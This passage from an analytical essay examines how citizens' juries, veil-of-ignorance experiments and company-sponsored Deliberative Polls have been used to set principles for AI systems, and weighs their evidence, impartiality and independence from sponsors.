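In the medical scenarios, the jurors thought accuracy would save lives and prevent wasted kidneys. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner needs to know she has won but not the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment, the jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was a single best person for a job, and they thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. The criminal justice scenario produced the most passionate debate. Many jurors wanted offenders to learn what they had to change, and some doubted that any machine could predict who would reoffend. Others thought a machine might at least be free of an individual officer's prejudices.

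Some jurors valued an explanation but were willing to give it up. Thirteen of the 36 thought it very or fairly important to explain a kidney decision, but 33 chose the system that could not give an explanation, so at least ten of the thirteen chose it. On the last day, according to the ICO, no juror concluded that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one thought that an AI decision needs an explanation where a human would not normally give one.

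The two juries voted much alike except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors gave six votes to each system and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B. A gap that large would appear by chance in about one comparison in fifty, so the chance of at least one across the four scenarios was up to 8 per cent. The two juries did better on Rawls's stability condition than the Scottish wind farm juries. But both heard the same witnesses, so their agreement cannot rule out an error that came from the evidence.

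### What surveys find

People who have not deliberated seem to answer very differently from the jurors. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom, 62 per cent said that an automated decision should always come with an explanation. Only 8 per cent considered accuracy more important than an explanation. The jurors' five days of study may not account for the difference.

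But much of it may come from the question people were asked. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Representative samples gave average ratings of about 3.7 out of 5 for how important it was that an accurate AI system be explainable. In other studies, participants moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. They leaned toward accuracy, and leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People had rated explanations most important under those same conditions.

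In the medical scenarios, the jurors therefore favoured the same side as people who face a trade-off without deliberating. The participants' average lean was slight, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, while 86 and 92 per cent of the jurors chose the most accurate system in the two medical scenarios. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison. Van der Veer and colleagues also report no votes on the scenarios from before the jurors heard the evidence, so it is unclear how much the five days changed their views.

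### Understanding the material

One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that AI had been "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" before the jury, "whereas now I feel like quite an expert". Feeling like an expert is weak evidence of understanding, and the published accounts mention no test of what the jurors learned.

The jurors' reasons are better evidence of competence. A group in Manchester observed that people cannot question system C and so cannot improve its results. Jurors also saw that the data on kidney transplants would come from patients who had been well enough to receive one, so an AI system would have little data on sicker patients who might still benefit. Statisticians call this selection bias, and spotting it in an unfamiliar setting takes some understanding. Jurors also made mistakes. One in Manchester wrote that system A was as accurate as a human in the criminal justice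 scenario, although it was less accurate than a human expert. Because the researchers chose which quotations to publish, the good ones show what someone in the room understood, which may be more than the average juror did.

### Deciding which witness to trust

The juries provide much less evidence about whether citizens can tell a reliable expert from an unreliable one. Freitas and Winfield were there to disagree about priorities, and a juror could choose between them without judging who had the facts right. The accuracy figures were part of the scenarios, so the jurors had to take them as given.

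Some experts would have challenged those figures. The ICO acknowledges that the trade-off may be a false dichotomy, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. It also acknowledges that the organisers arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out how robust the systems were. They accepted these simplifications to give the jurors a clear choice. A juror who suspected that the choice was artificial still had to pick A, B or C, so she had little reason to act on her suspicion.

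The choice of witnesses also differed between scenarios. The medical videos featured a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For recruitment and criminal justice, the jurors heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. One juror defended a vote on stroke diagnosis by citing evidence that "most stroke victims don't usually ask how the stroke was diagnosed". Relying on that testimony is sensible if it is correct, but the juror had little means of checking it.

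In 2019 Kennedy, Steedman and Jones held a one-day jury of twelve people on data-driven systems, with two of the researchers as the only expert witnesses and the third as facilitator. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (2022), they accept that this shaped the jurors' conclusions but argue that no choice of experts would have been neutral. That may be true, but some choices are still better than others. Two independent experts would at least let jurors notice where the experts disagree, which jurors cannot do if they hear only the organizers.

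### Weighing values

The juries did best on questions of value. Their votes varied between scenarios for relevant reasons, such as how urgent the decision was and whether the person could act on an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation in all circumstances might not match citizens' preferences.

However, the votes reflect jurors' beliefs about the systems as well as their values. In the criminal justice scenario, 15 jurors chose A, which makes twenty-five wrong decisions in a hundred, compared with five for C. They may have thought explanations worth the extra errors. But one juror wrote that accuracy mattered less there because the data were "so subjective anyway", which calls the 95 per cent figure into doubt. If accuracy means agreement with past decisions, and those decisions were biased, a very accurate system will repeat the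 bias. Someone who reasons this way may choose A without caring more about explanations than a person who chooses C. A sponsor who wants to know the jurors' values has to read their reasons as well as count their votes.

The wording may also have biased the medical verdicts. The ICO acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. Industry specialists who discussed the results wondered whether the jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being a patient with a wrong diagnosis.

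### The argument that citizens lack the capacity

*Citizens' assemblies*, by Elstub and Khoban, traces scepticism about the public's ability to deliberate competently on complex issues back to Plato. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that people choose rationally when they shop, because the result affects them directly, but have little incentive to learn about policies that mostly affect others. He thought this made their political views impulsive and easily swayed by propaganda. Philip Converse, a political scientist, argued that many people have only "non-attitudes" on public issues, meaning that their answers fluctuate because they know little about the issues. Anthony Downs added that political ignorance is rational, since a single vote hardly ever changes an election.

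In 2016, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels and the philosopher Jason Brennan used arguments of this kind against deliberative democracy. Achen and Bartels called it "an idealistic version of liberalism" and Brennan called it a "fantasy". They thought its supporters were naive about the public's capacity to reason and become informed.

Much of the older argument concerns motive more than ability. A juror with one vote in eighteen, five free days and £500 has reasons to pay attention that an ordinary voter lacks. Elstub and Marit Böker reply to the sceptics that members of mini-publics do develop informed and coherent views on complex issues when they have varied information and good facilitation. The newer sceptics concede much of this. Brennan accepts that there is evidence "this kind of moderated deliberation can work", but worries that parties and interest groups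 would pressure any mini-public with real power. Achen and Bartels point out that the British Columbia assembly had little influence on the wider public.

Neither worry shows that the members of a mini-public are incompetent, and the stand-in claim applies only to people in good conditions. But the reply from mini-public research is weaker than it looks, because a group can hold informed and coherent views and still have trusted the wrong expert. The reply also depends on organizers providing good conditions.

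### Two panels that began without the basics

Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of two later panels on digital technology at which, by their account in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, the organizers did not provide them. In early 2023, the European Commission gathered 150 people from across the European Union (EU) for three weekends on virtual worlds, computer-generated environments in which people meet and do business. A year later, during its presidency of the EU Council, the Belgian government brought together 60 Belgians for three weekends on AI.

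The Belgian organizers chose to give no initial briefing or strict definition of AI. They handed out a list of books, films and television series that included *Blade Runner 2049*, *Black Mirror* and a book by the president of Microsoft. At the panel on virtual worlds, experts answered the members' first questions only at the end of the opening weekend, and their answers alternated with comic ones from an improvisational theatre troupe. In the last working session, when the members were finalising their recommendations, one asked for a definition of the metaverse, a common name for virtual worlds.

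The members were also poorly placed to judge the experts. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke to the Commission's panel, and the organizers played a promotional video about the company's own use of virtual worlds without critical comment. They said little about the experts' possible conflicts of interest, so the members had little basis for taking them into account. In Belgium, the organizers changed the line-up for the final weekend because they thought the members had become too critical of AI.

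More than a quarter of the Commission panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, and only one mentioned binding legislation. The Belgian panel voiced many concerns about risks, but its proposals mostly favoured making the EU a competitive leader in AI. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels lent public approval to policies that large technology companies had helped to shape. They are committed critics of such panels and had no comparison group, so better informed members might have recommended much the same. But the missing briefing and the changed line-up do not depend on their interpretation. Both failures are matters of degree and easy to correct, since the 2019 juries had impartial witnesses and an independent panel that checked their materials for bias.

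### Cases that nobody has met

Even a competent, well-briefed panel may not meet Rawls's requirement that the case be actual, familiar and not especially difficult. All three AI systems in the 2019 scenarios were imaginary. A YouGov poll for the RSA, a British charity, found that only 14 per cent of the public knew of automated decisions in hiring and 9 per cent in criminal justice, so few jurors can have known that anything similar existed.

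The Commission's panel on virtual worlds considered scenarios much further from reality. On the second day, its members cut up magazines to make collages of utopian and dystopian virtual worlds in 2050. Petit and Oleart report that members produced these visions before they had enough information to connect them to reality, and that the visions became the basis of the final recommendations. Questions about future AI behaviour raise the same problem even when organizers handle them well. Suppose a panel must decide when an AI system that runs a company's purchasing should need human approval. Members who have never worked with such a system, however intelligent and well-meaning, have to guess how often it would request approval, what mistakes it would make and how soon people would approve its requests without reading them.

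A judgment that fails Rawls's test can still be right, but a verdict on an unfamiliar case is closer to a prediction of what jurors will think once they have experienced it. Nussberger and colleagues offer some evidence that such views are unsettled. The stakes had a small effect on the trade-off people preferred when each participant saw several versions of a case, with higher and lower stakes. The effect was about half as large when each participant saw only one version.

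Defenders can reply that concrete scenarios connect the question to ordinary experience. Nobody in Coventry had encountered system B, but many jurors had probably had a job application rejected without being told why, and whether an employer owes a reason is an old question. Most jurors used such comparisons when they said that AI should give an explanation where a human would. That rule does not depend on any particular technology. But some of the industry specialists thought the human standard too low, because people often give explanations that flatter themselves. The rule also offers no guidance where an AI system does something that no human has done before.

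Jurors did not agree more about familiar situations, either. Recruitment was the only scenario of the four on which the juries differed, and it was probably the most familiar, especially to people who had answered an advertisement on a job website. Jurors were nearly unanimous about strokes and kidney transplants, which most people have never experienced. They may have agreed there because saving lives matters so much, or because they had little experience to set against the accuracy figures.

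A second reply is that people are getting to know AI by using it daily. By late 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 61 per cent of people in the United Kingdom had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 40 per cent had used them. Nussberger and colleagues expect experience to make people's preferences about accuracy and explanation more stable. This should help panels that consider how a chatbot ought to behave. It will help less with systems that make decisions about people out of their sight, since only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits. Using a technology also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. The member who asked what the metaverse was had already had the chance to spend a weekend in a virtual world the organizers had built for the panel.

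Experience also goes out of date. In the 2019 scenarios, the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain. A present-day chatbot will produce a fluent explanation of almost any answer, and people now need to know whether that explanation matches how the system reached the answer. The jurors didn't have to consider this, because an explanation in the scenarios was either genuine or absent. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance that the juries informed, has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

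Organizers can reduce members' unfamiliarity with an AI system already in use by letting them work with it for some weeks, showing them records of what it did, and having them hear from people affected by its decisions. These methods are unavailable for a system that nobody has built, and no panel can include anyone who has lived with it. In that case, a sponsor can ask the panel for provisional advice and put the question to a new panel once the system is in use.

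## Impartiality: choosing AI principles behind a veil of ignorance

A panel member who understands an AI system well may also see which rule would suit her best. Organizers can ask members to set aside their own interests, but they cannot make a member forget her job or whether she is ill. John Rawls's veil of ignorance avoids this problem by imagining people who do not know such things about themselves. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this thought experiment into a real one, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant. Iason Gabriel, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed the veil as a way to arrive at fair AI principles.

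### What the veil hides

Rawls imagines a group of people, whom he calls the parties, agreeing on principles of justice for their society's basic institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties do not know their class, race, sex, talents, intelligence or religion, what they value in life, or how rich their society is. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and other sciences, and that people need rights, opportunities and income whatever their aims. Someone who knew she was rich might insist on low taxes, but a party who could turn out to be rich or poor wants terms she could accept either way.

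Rawls compares the parties behind the veil to trustees, each of whom tries to do the best for one person and takes no interest in how the others fare. They don't have to be generous to be impartial, because they lack the information they would need to favour themselves. Members of a mini-public have all of that information, so the organizers have to rely on their willingness to be fair. Rawls's 1951 test against personal gain would exclude a judge who had a stake in the case, but behind the veil everyone has a stake without knowing what it is.

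Critics object that nobody could choose rationally without knowing her own values. Rawls's defenders reply that the parties know what anyone needs, which is enough for choosing basic institutions. Rawls thought of the setting as a way to organize arguments, not as a realistic situation, and a person can enter it at any time by reasoning only from the permitted information. A landlord on a housing panel could try this by using only arguments that do not depend on her being a landlord. But neither she nor the facilitator could be sure that her interests hadn't influenced which of those arguments convinced her.

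The economist John Harsanyi proposed a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which of these people she is. Rawls wanted a thicker veil because people's present desires may result from injustice. If many people in a segregated society have racist preferences, a chooser who weighs every desire equally will let those preferences shape the principles. Rawls also thought the parties would choose the principle under which the worst-off fare best, a strategy called maximin, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest average return.

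### The harvesting game

Weidinger and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. In all but one of the studies, the participants thought the other three players were human, but they were computer programs. More trees meant a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant had to choose its principle:

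- The *prioritarian* principle told it to "collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged at the start", which helped those in sparse fields.
- The *maximization* principle told it to "collect as many trees as possible", which helped those in dense fields.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a field and randomly selected who would choose behind the veil. The control group learned their fields before choosing a principle, while those behind the veil learned theirs only afterwards. Participants then saw the harvest and explained their choice in their own words. Finally, they received a new random field and, knowing their position, said which principle they would choose for another round. In most of the studies, the procedure took about 11 or 12 minutes.

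An invented example shows why the choice behind the veil is informative. Suppose the fields yield 10, 20, 40 and 50 trees without help, and the assistant can add either 20 trees to each dense field or 10 to each sparse one. Maximization gives harvests of 10, 20, 60 and 70, an average of 40. The prioritarian principle gives 20, 30, 40 and 50, an average of 35. A participant who is equally likely to get each field and cares only about her average winnings should choose maximization. If she chooses the prioritarian principle, she gives up five trees on average, either because she wants to protect herself against getting the worst field or because she thinks the principle is fairer.

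The experimental veil was strict, but it hid only which field was the participant's own. Participants still knew their own income, politics and religion, and they knew how each principle would affect every field. The veil was therefore closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's.

### How many chose to help the worst-off

The veil made people significantly more likely to choose the prioritarian principle in four of the five studies.

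| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger sample, with the plan registered in advance | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Participants harvested trees themselves in a video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

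An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. The small studies' estimates of the odds ratio are very imprecise. In study 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6.

The actual shares are harder to establish. Weidinger and colleagues say that a majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary on DeepMind's website, put the share at almost 75 per cent. They describe the control group's share both as almost 25 per cent and as about half the share behind the veil, which would be around 37 per cent. Each principle favoured two of the four fields, so a control group whose members followed only their own interests would have split about evenly. Both figures are lower than that, so some people in sparse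 fields must have sent the assistant to help the players in dense ones.

Gabriel and McKee also write that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but study 5 showed no significant effect. Its participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need to see a principle in words before they reason about it morally. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may have nudged participants in the other studies toward the prioritarian principle. Chance could also explain the difference, since study 5 was the smallest and study 4, only slightly larger, barely reached significance. If the wording matters, whoever drafts the options for a panel can influence its choice even when no member knows who stands to gain.

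The researchers also left out 407 people, about one in six, who failed a comprehension test. The results therefore cover only people who understood the task, but a mini-public cannot dismiss a sixth of its members before the vote.

### Reasons and second thoughts

People behind the veil were more likely to mention fairness or equality when they explained their choice. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent, and political views for at most 2.5 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and does not just make them cautious.

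This comparison is biased toward the fairness explanation. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just sent help to the disadvantaged will naturally describe that as fair, whereas the questions about risk concerned their general attitudes. In study 4, participants knew that the other players were programs, so there was nobody to be fair to, yet the veil still pushed them toward the prioritarian principle. Some of them may have wanted to protect themselves in case they got a bad field.

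*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) provides better evidence against a pure risk explanation. Participants made ordinary investment decisions and also chose how to distribute wealth in a group without knowing their own place in it. Both kinds of decision offered them the same chances of the same amounts of money, so any difference between their choices reflects a concern for equality or total wealth. Participants fell into distinct types according to these concerns, and the types were unrelated to their attitudes to risk.

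Rawls hoped that people would still endorse their principles after the veil had lifted. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues looked at participants whose first choice had benefited them but would not benefit them in their new field. In study 2, the veil made these participants more likely to keep the prioritarian principle. Of those who had chosen it behind the veil, 66 per cent chose it again, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. The veil did not have this effect on maximization, which only 29 per cent of those who had chosen it behind the veil chose again, compared with 33 per cent in the control group.

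The test was also undemanding. The second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle. They had just written down their reasons, and those who had appealed to fairness may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The groups were also not strictly comparable. Everyone in this part of the control group had knowingly chosen the principle that benefited her, so many presumably acted from self-interest and had good reason to switch. The higher figure for people behind the veil therefore need not reflect any deeper commitment, although a defender could fairly answer that the veil is supposed to prevent self-interested choices.

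### More than two options

Participants had to choose between helping the worst-off and maximizing the total, with no option to combine the two. In an older experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered 34 groups of five students four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average with a limit on inequality. After instruction and practice rounds, each group talked for at least five minutes and tried to reach a unanimous decision, without knowing which income each member would receive. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger et al., 2026) reports that 23 groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, and seven reached no agreement.

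The prioritarian majority in the harvesting game may therefore partly result from the lack of a compromise option. A person who wanted a minimum for everyone and the largest total above it would have had to choose whichever of the two principles was closer to her view. The comparison with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's study is imperfect because their students decided about income and had to agree unanimously, which itself encourages compromise. Weidinger and colleagues accept that researchers should test mixed principles for AI.

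Deck and colleagues also repeated the older experiment with groups of AI agents. In their main run, 29 of 33 groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, but the result depended heavily on the underlying model. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of 33 on American models. These results are better evidence about the models than about what people would choose.

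Even without a veil, a person can keep self-interest out of a decision by deciding for others in a matter that does not affect her, as a social planner would. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments and found that people prefer different distributions behind a veil than they do as planners. Most members of a national panel have only a small personal stake, so they are closer to planners. If both positions are impartial but lead to different choices, impartiality alone cannot determine which principle is right. Schokkaert and Tarroux also found that people care a great deal about why incomes differ. Players in the harvesting game got their fields by luck, and people might support the worst-off less when they think some of them could have worked harder.

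### Seeing another person's side

A panel member cannot forget her own position, but discussion counters self-interest by letting her learn about other people's. Muradova (2020), in *Seeing the Other Side?*, argues that deliberation makes judgments more reflective by getting people to engage in what psychologists call perspective-taking, which means actively imagining another person's experiences, views and feelings. In a reflective judgment, a person weighs conflicting arguments before she decides. Perspective-taking requires accurate information about the other person's life, since people otherwise fall back on stereotypes. It usually also needs a prompt, and personal stories seem to work well.

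Muradova studied the Irish Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 randomly selected members met over 11 weekends starting in 2016 to discuss abortion, climate change and three other subjects. They heard personal testimony as well as expert evidence. Muradova interviewed 11 members, analysed survey data from the assembly and ran a laboratory experiment on the effect of deliberation. The main finding was that how much deliberation prompted people to reflect depended on their existing disposition to take others' perspectives. Muradova's thesis, *Reasoning Across the Divide*, makes the stronger claim that discussion itself elicits perspective-taking and so makes political thinking less biased.

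The assembly provides limited support for the stronger claim. The accounts come from only 11 of the 99 members and may make the process sound more thoughtful than it was. Survey data can show that perspective-taking and reflection are correlated, but not that one causes the other. There was also no second assembly without personal stories to compare this one with. The laboratory experiment provides some evidence about cause, but it cannot reproduce the assembly's 11 weekends. If people's existing dispositions matter as much as Muradova finds, a lottery will produce some panels that are better at perspective-taking than others.

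By contrast, Pacific Standard's *Considering Your Opponent's Perspective Isn't Likely to Change Your View* describes a study in which adopting a political opponent's point of view could harden people's original positions. Both findings may be correct, since imagining an opponent's view is different from hearing her explain it over several weekends. But organizers cannot assume that telling members to consider the other side will make them more open-minded.

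People can succeed at taking another person's perspective without being impartial. A skilled negotiator, for example, uses her understanding of the other side to get a better deal. Sympathy can also create bias. In one mechanism Muradova describes, the other person comes to seem more like oneself, which may lead a member to favour that person over others whose stories she has not heard. Suppose a panel on AI in hiring hears a moving account from a rejected applicant and nothing from the people who would have got jobs under a different system. Its members may take the applicant's perspective perfectly and still treat the absent people unfairly.

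The veil has the opposite weakness. It gives a chooser reason to care about every position she might occupy, but no knowledge of what those positions are like. A bar chart could show a participant that a sparse field yields fewer trees, but it could not show a healthy person behind a veil how much a year's delay in treatment matters to someone in pain. Perspective-taking helps participants gain the sympathetic knowledge that Rawls required of a competent judge, and the veil helps them care equally about every interest, so organizers who want impartial judgments have reason to want both.

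### The problem of the second best

Meeting one more condition may not always bring a panel closer to the ideal. The general theory of the second best, from economics, states that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be best. For example, a polluting monopoly would ideally be replaced by competing firms that don't pollute. But if the government cannot control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make matters worse, because competing firms will produce more and pollute more. The Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) argues that the theory has a significant implication for Rawls's method.

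The same thing can happen to a panel member. Suppose the panel is considering whether an AI system that allocates hospital appointments should put the sickest patients first. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fully informed and impartial judge would support the rule at 0.7. One member has a chronic illness and stands to benefit from the rule, which raises her support by 0.2. She also wrongly believes that the system cannot identify the sickest patients, which lowers her support by 0.2.

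| | She knows her own health | A veil hides her health |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Briefing corrects her false belief | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With neither remedy, her two errors cancel out and she arrives at the right answer by luck. The veil alone or the briefing alone moves her 0.2 away from it, and the two together bring her back. If both errors had pushed in the same direction, either remedy alone would have helped. The theory therefore shows that nobody can assume a partial improvement will succeed without knowing which errors remain and which way they push, but it does not show that partial improvements usually fail.

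The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistaken assumption that an option sharing more features with the ideal must be better than one sharing fewer. In Amartya Sen's example, a person likes red wine best and white wine second, but may like a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. Estlund also argues, in *Utopophobia*, that a standard of justice can be correct even if no society is ever likely to meet it. Similarly, the idealized citizen may be the right standard for mini-publics even though no panel will ever meet it, so the impossibility of full information is not an objection to philosophers who use that standard. But organizers cannot justify a panel merely by listing the features it shares with the idealized citizen.

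The harvesting game met one idealizing condition strictly and left out others. Participants who chose behind the veil could not favour themselves, which no mini-public can guarantee. But they heard no witnesses, discussed nothing and finished in minutes. Rawls's parties, by contrast, have general knowledge of economics and psychology to make up for what they do not know about themselves. Lacking such knowledge did little harm in the game because the consequences of each choice were simple. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that real uses of AI will often be less clear. People who do not understand how a system works may then impartially choose a rule that harms the people they mean to help.

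Because the experiment left so much out, its two groups differed only in whether they knew their field, which makes it better evidence of what impartiality contributes. That does not make it good evidence of what people would choose if they were impartial, informed and unhurried, since discussion or a third option might have changed the result. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that the study was a proof of concept and that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures.

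The fallacy affects mini-publics too. Briefings may help a self-interested member see more clearly which rule would benefit her, as they might help the seller of bottled water. Making members better informed therefore does not guarantee a better verdict if they remain partial. Researchers could compare panels with and without briefings, discussion and a veil of ignorance to find out how each combination changes members' choices. But they could not tell from this which combination was best, because they would need to know what an ideal judge would choose.

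In Dolan's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and Gabriel ask whether the veil could "help augment deliberative processes". Organizers could try this by having a panel choose a rule before anyone knows whom it will affect. For example, a panel could decide how to divide an AI tutor's time between strong and weak pupils before the government announces which schools will have the tutor. Members would still have briefings and discussions, but they wouldn't know whether their own children's schools had been chosen. However, they would still know whether their children were strong or weak pupils, and organizers couldn't hide that from them.

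## Independence from the sponsor: Deliberative Polls commissioned by AI companies

Even a panel made up entirely of fair-minded people can give a biased answer if someone with a stake in the outcome wrote the question. Suppose a casino company asks a panel whether its new branch should close at two or at four in the morning. The members may weigh the interests of gamblers and neighbours impartially, but they cannot answer that the town does not want a casino. Rawls's 1951 tests would not detect this bias because they apply to the judge and the hearing, not to the choice of case. AI companies have commissioned several panels on how their own products should behave, and the published question lists show what the members were free to reject.

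### Five forums in four years

Meta has held a Community Forum every year since 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The forums are Deliberative Polls held on an online platform, where software moderates the small groups. The first concerned bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The second, in October 2023, concerned the principles that should guide how AI chatbots engage with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al. 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, while 1,108 people in control groups answered the questionnaires without deliberating. Meta chose the countries. Over one weekend, the small groups worked through 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against it, and put questions to panels of competing experts. An advisory committee vetted the briefings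 and supplied many of the experts.

The third forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, and about 1,000 others served as controls, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Lab. Participants wanted users to choose actively what an agent remembers about them and agents to be open about the tasks they complete.

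Two more forums followed in November 2025. Meta's own forum brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The other, the first Industry-Wide Forum, brought together 503 participants in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The Lab ran it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them.

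Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, has said that more companies would join a second Industry-Wide Forum in 2026. The Lab's page for a symposium it held that July, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum, and no results from the second seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How opinion moved

The 2023 participants cared most about being told what a chatbot was doing and having some control over it. The table shows the percentage who favoured each of five positions before and after deliberation.

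| Position | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Make chatbots humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
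| Let users interact in any way they desire within the law, informed or not | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

In the glasses forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for letting the wearer control when the AI processes her surroundings rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Opposition to glasses that are always processing and decide for themselves what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Support for having no rules about their use in public fell from 35.8 to 24.3 per cent.

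Some of the changes are smaller than they look, because people who had no opinion at first formed one. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose by 7.3 points, but the share who did not know or did not answer fell by 7.4 points, and the average rating hardly moved (p = 0.38). The glasses report says that the control group allows a comparison to isolate the effect of the event, but it compares the two groups only before the event. Its before-and-after figures therefore include any change that comes from answering the same questions twice.

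The published summaries of the Industry-Wide Forum describe its findings qualitatively. Participants favoured using agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalizing an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms over agents that guess those norms from location or language.

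Chang and colleagues call the 2023 results generalizable to each country's population, which is too strong. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels that anyone can join, and about 9 per cent of them deliberated. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for differences in interest in AI. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT by autumn 2023, whereas only 40 per cent of the UK public had used one a year later. Dropout may add to the problem. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in one forum's treatment and control groups completed the final survey.

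### What the members could not reject

Participants in the 2023 forum rejected some chatbot features. Large majorities opposed humanlike chatbots that do not tell users they are chatbots, and more than 70 per cent in every country wanted to rule out romance between chatbots and users. But the agenda presupposed the product and the company's right to sell it. None of the 38 proposals addressed whether companies should offer chatbots to the public at all, whether a government should license them, or who should pay when one causes harm.

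The list for the glasses was similar. Participants considered three ways in which the glasses might record, and then who should decide how people use them: the users, companies, governments, the AI assistant on the glasses or, in workplaces and schools, the institution. They could also say that there should be no rules. No proposal would have kept the glasses off the market. Yet after deliberating, only 31 to 39 per cent of participants agreed with each of four statements that the glasses would improve their ability to do what they wanted or needed in daily life or at work.

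The proposals about recording were also worded from the wearer's point of view. They refer to "my environment" and to what "I" should control, and none gives people being filmed a say. Many participants objected that constant recording would invade other people's privacy, and one said it would disrespect people who may not want the glasses to capture them. But the questionnaire didn't let participants support a rule requiring bystanders' consent. At least while few people own such glasses, most people will be filmed by them more often than they film others, so an impartial questionnaire would have asked about both positions.

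Participants rated each proposal separately, so anyone who disliked the product could oppose them all, but readers could not tell the reason from the figures. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants would rather nobody sold the glasses, and that all 100 think the wearer should control the recording if somebody does. The published result would be 100 per cent support for control by the wearer, which a reader could easily mistake for approval of the glasses.

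Some versions of the Public Justification Principle compare a law with having no law. This comparison is ambiguous for a rule about a product, because a citizen can compare the rule with having no rule or with having no product, and she may judge it differently in each case. The forums provide evidence only about the first comparison. That is enough for a company that has decided to sell glasses and wants to know how they should work, but it doesn't show that informed citizens have accepted the glasses themselves.

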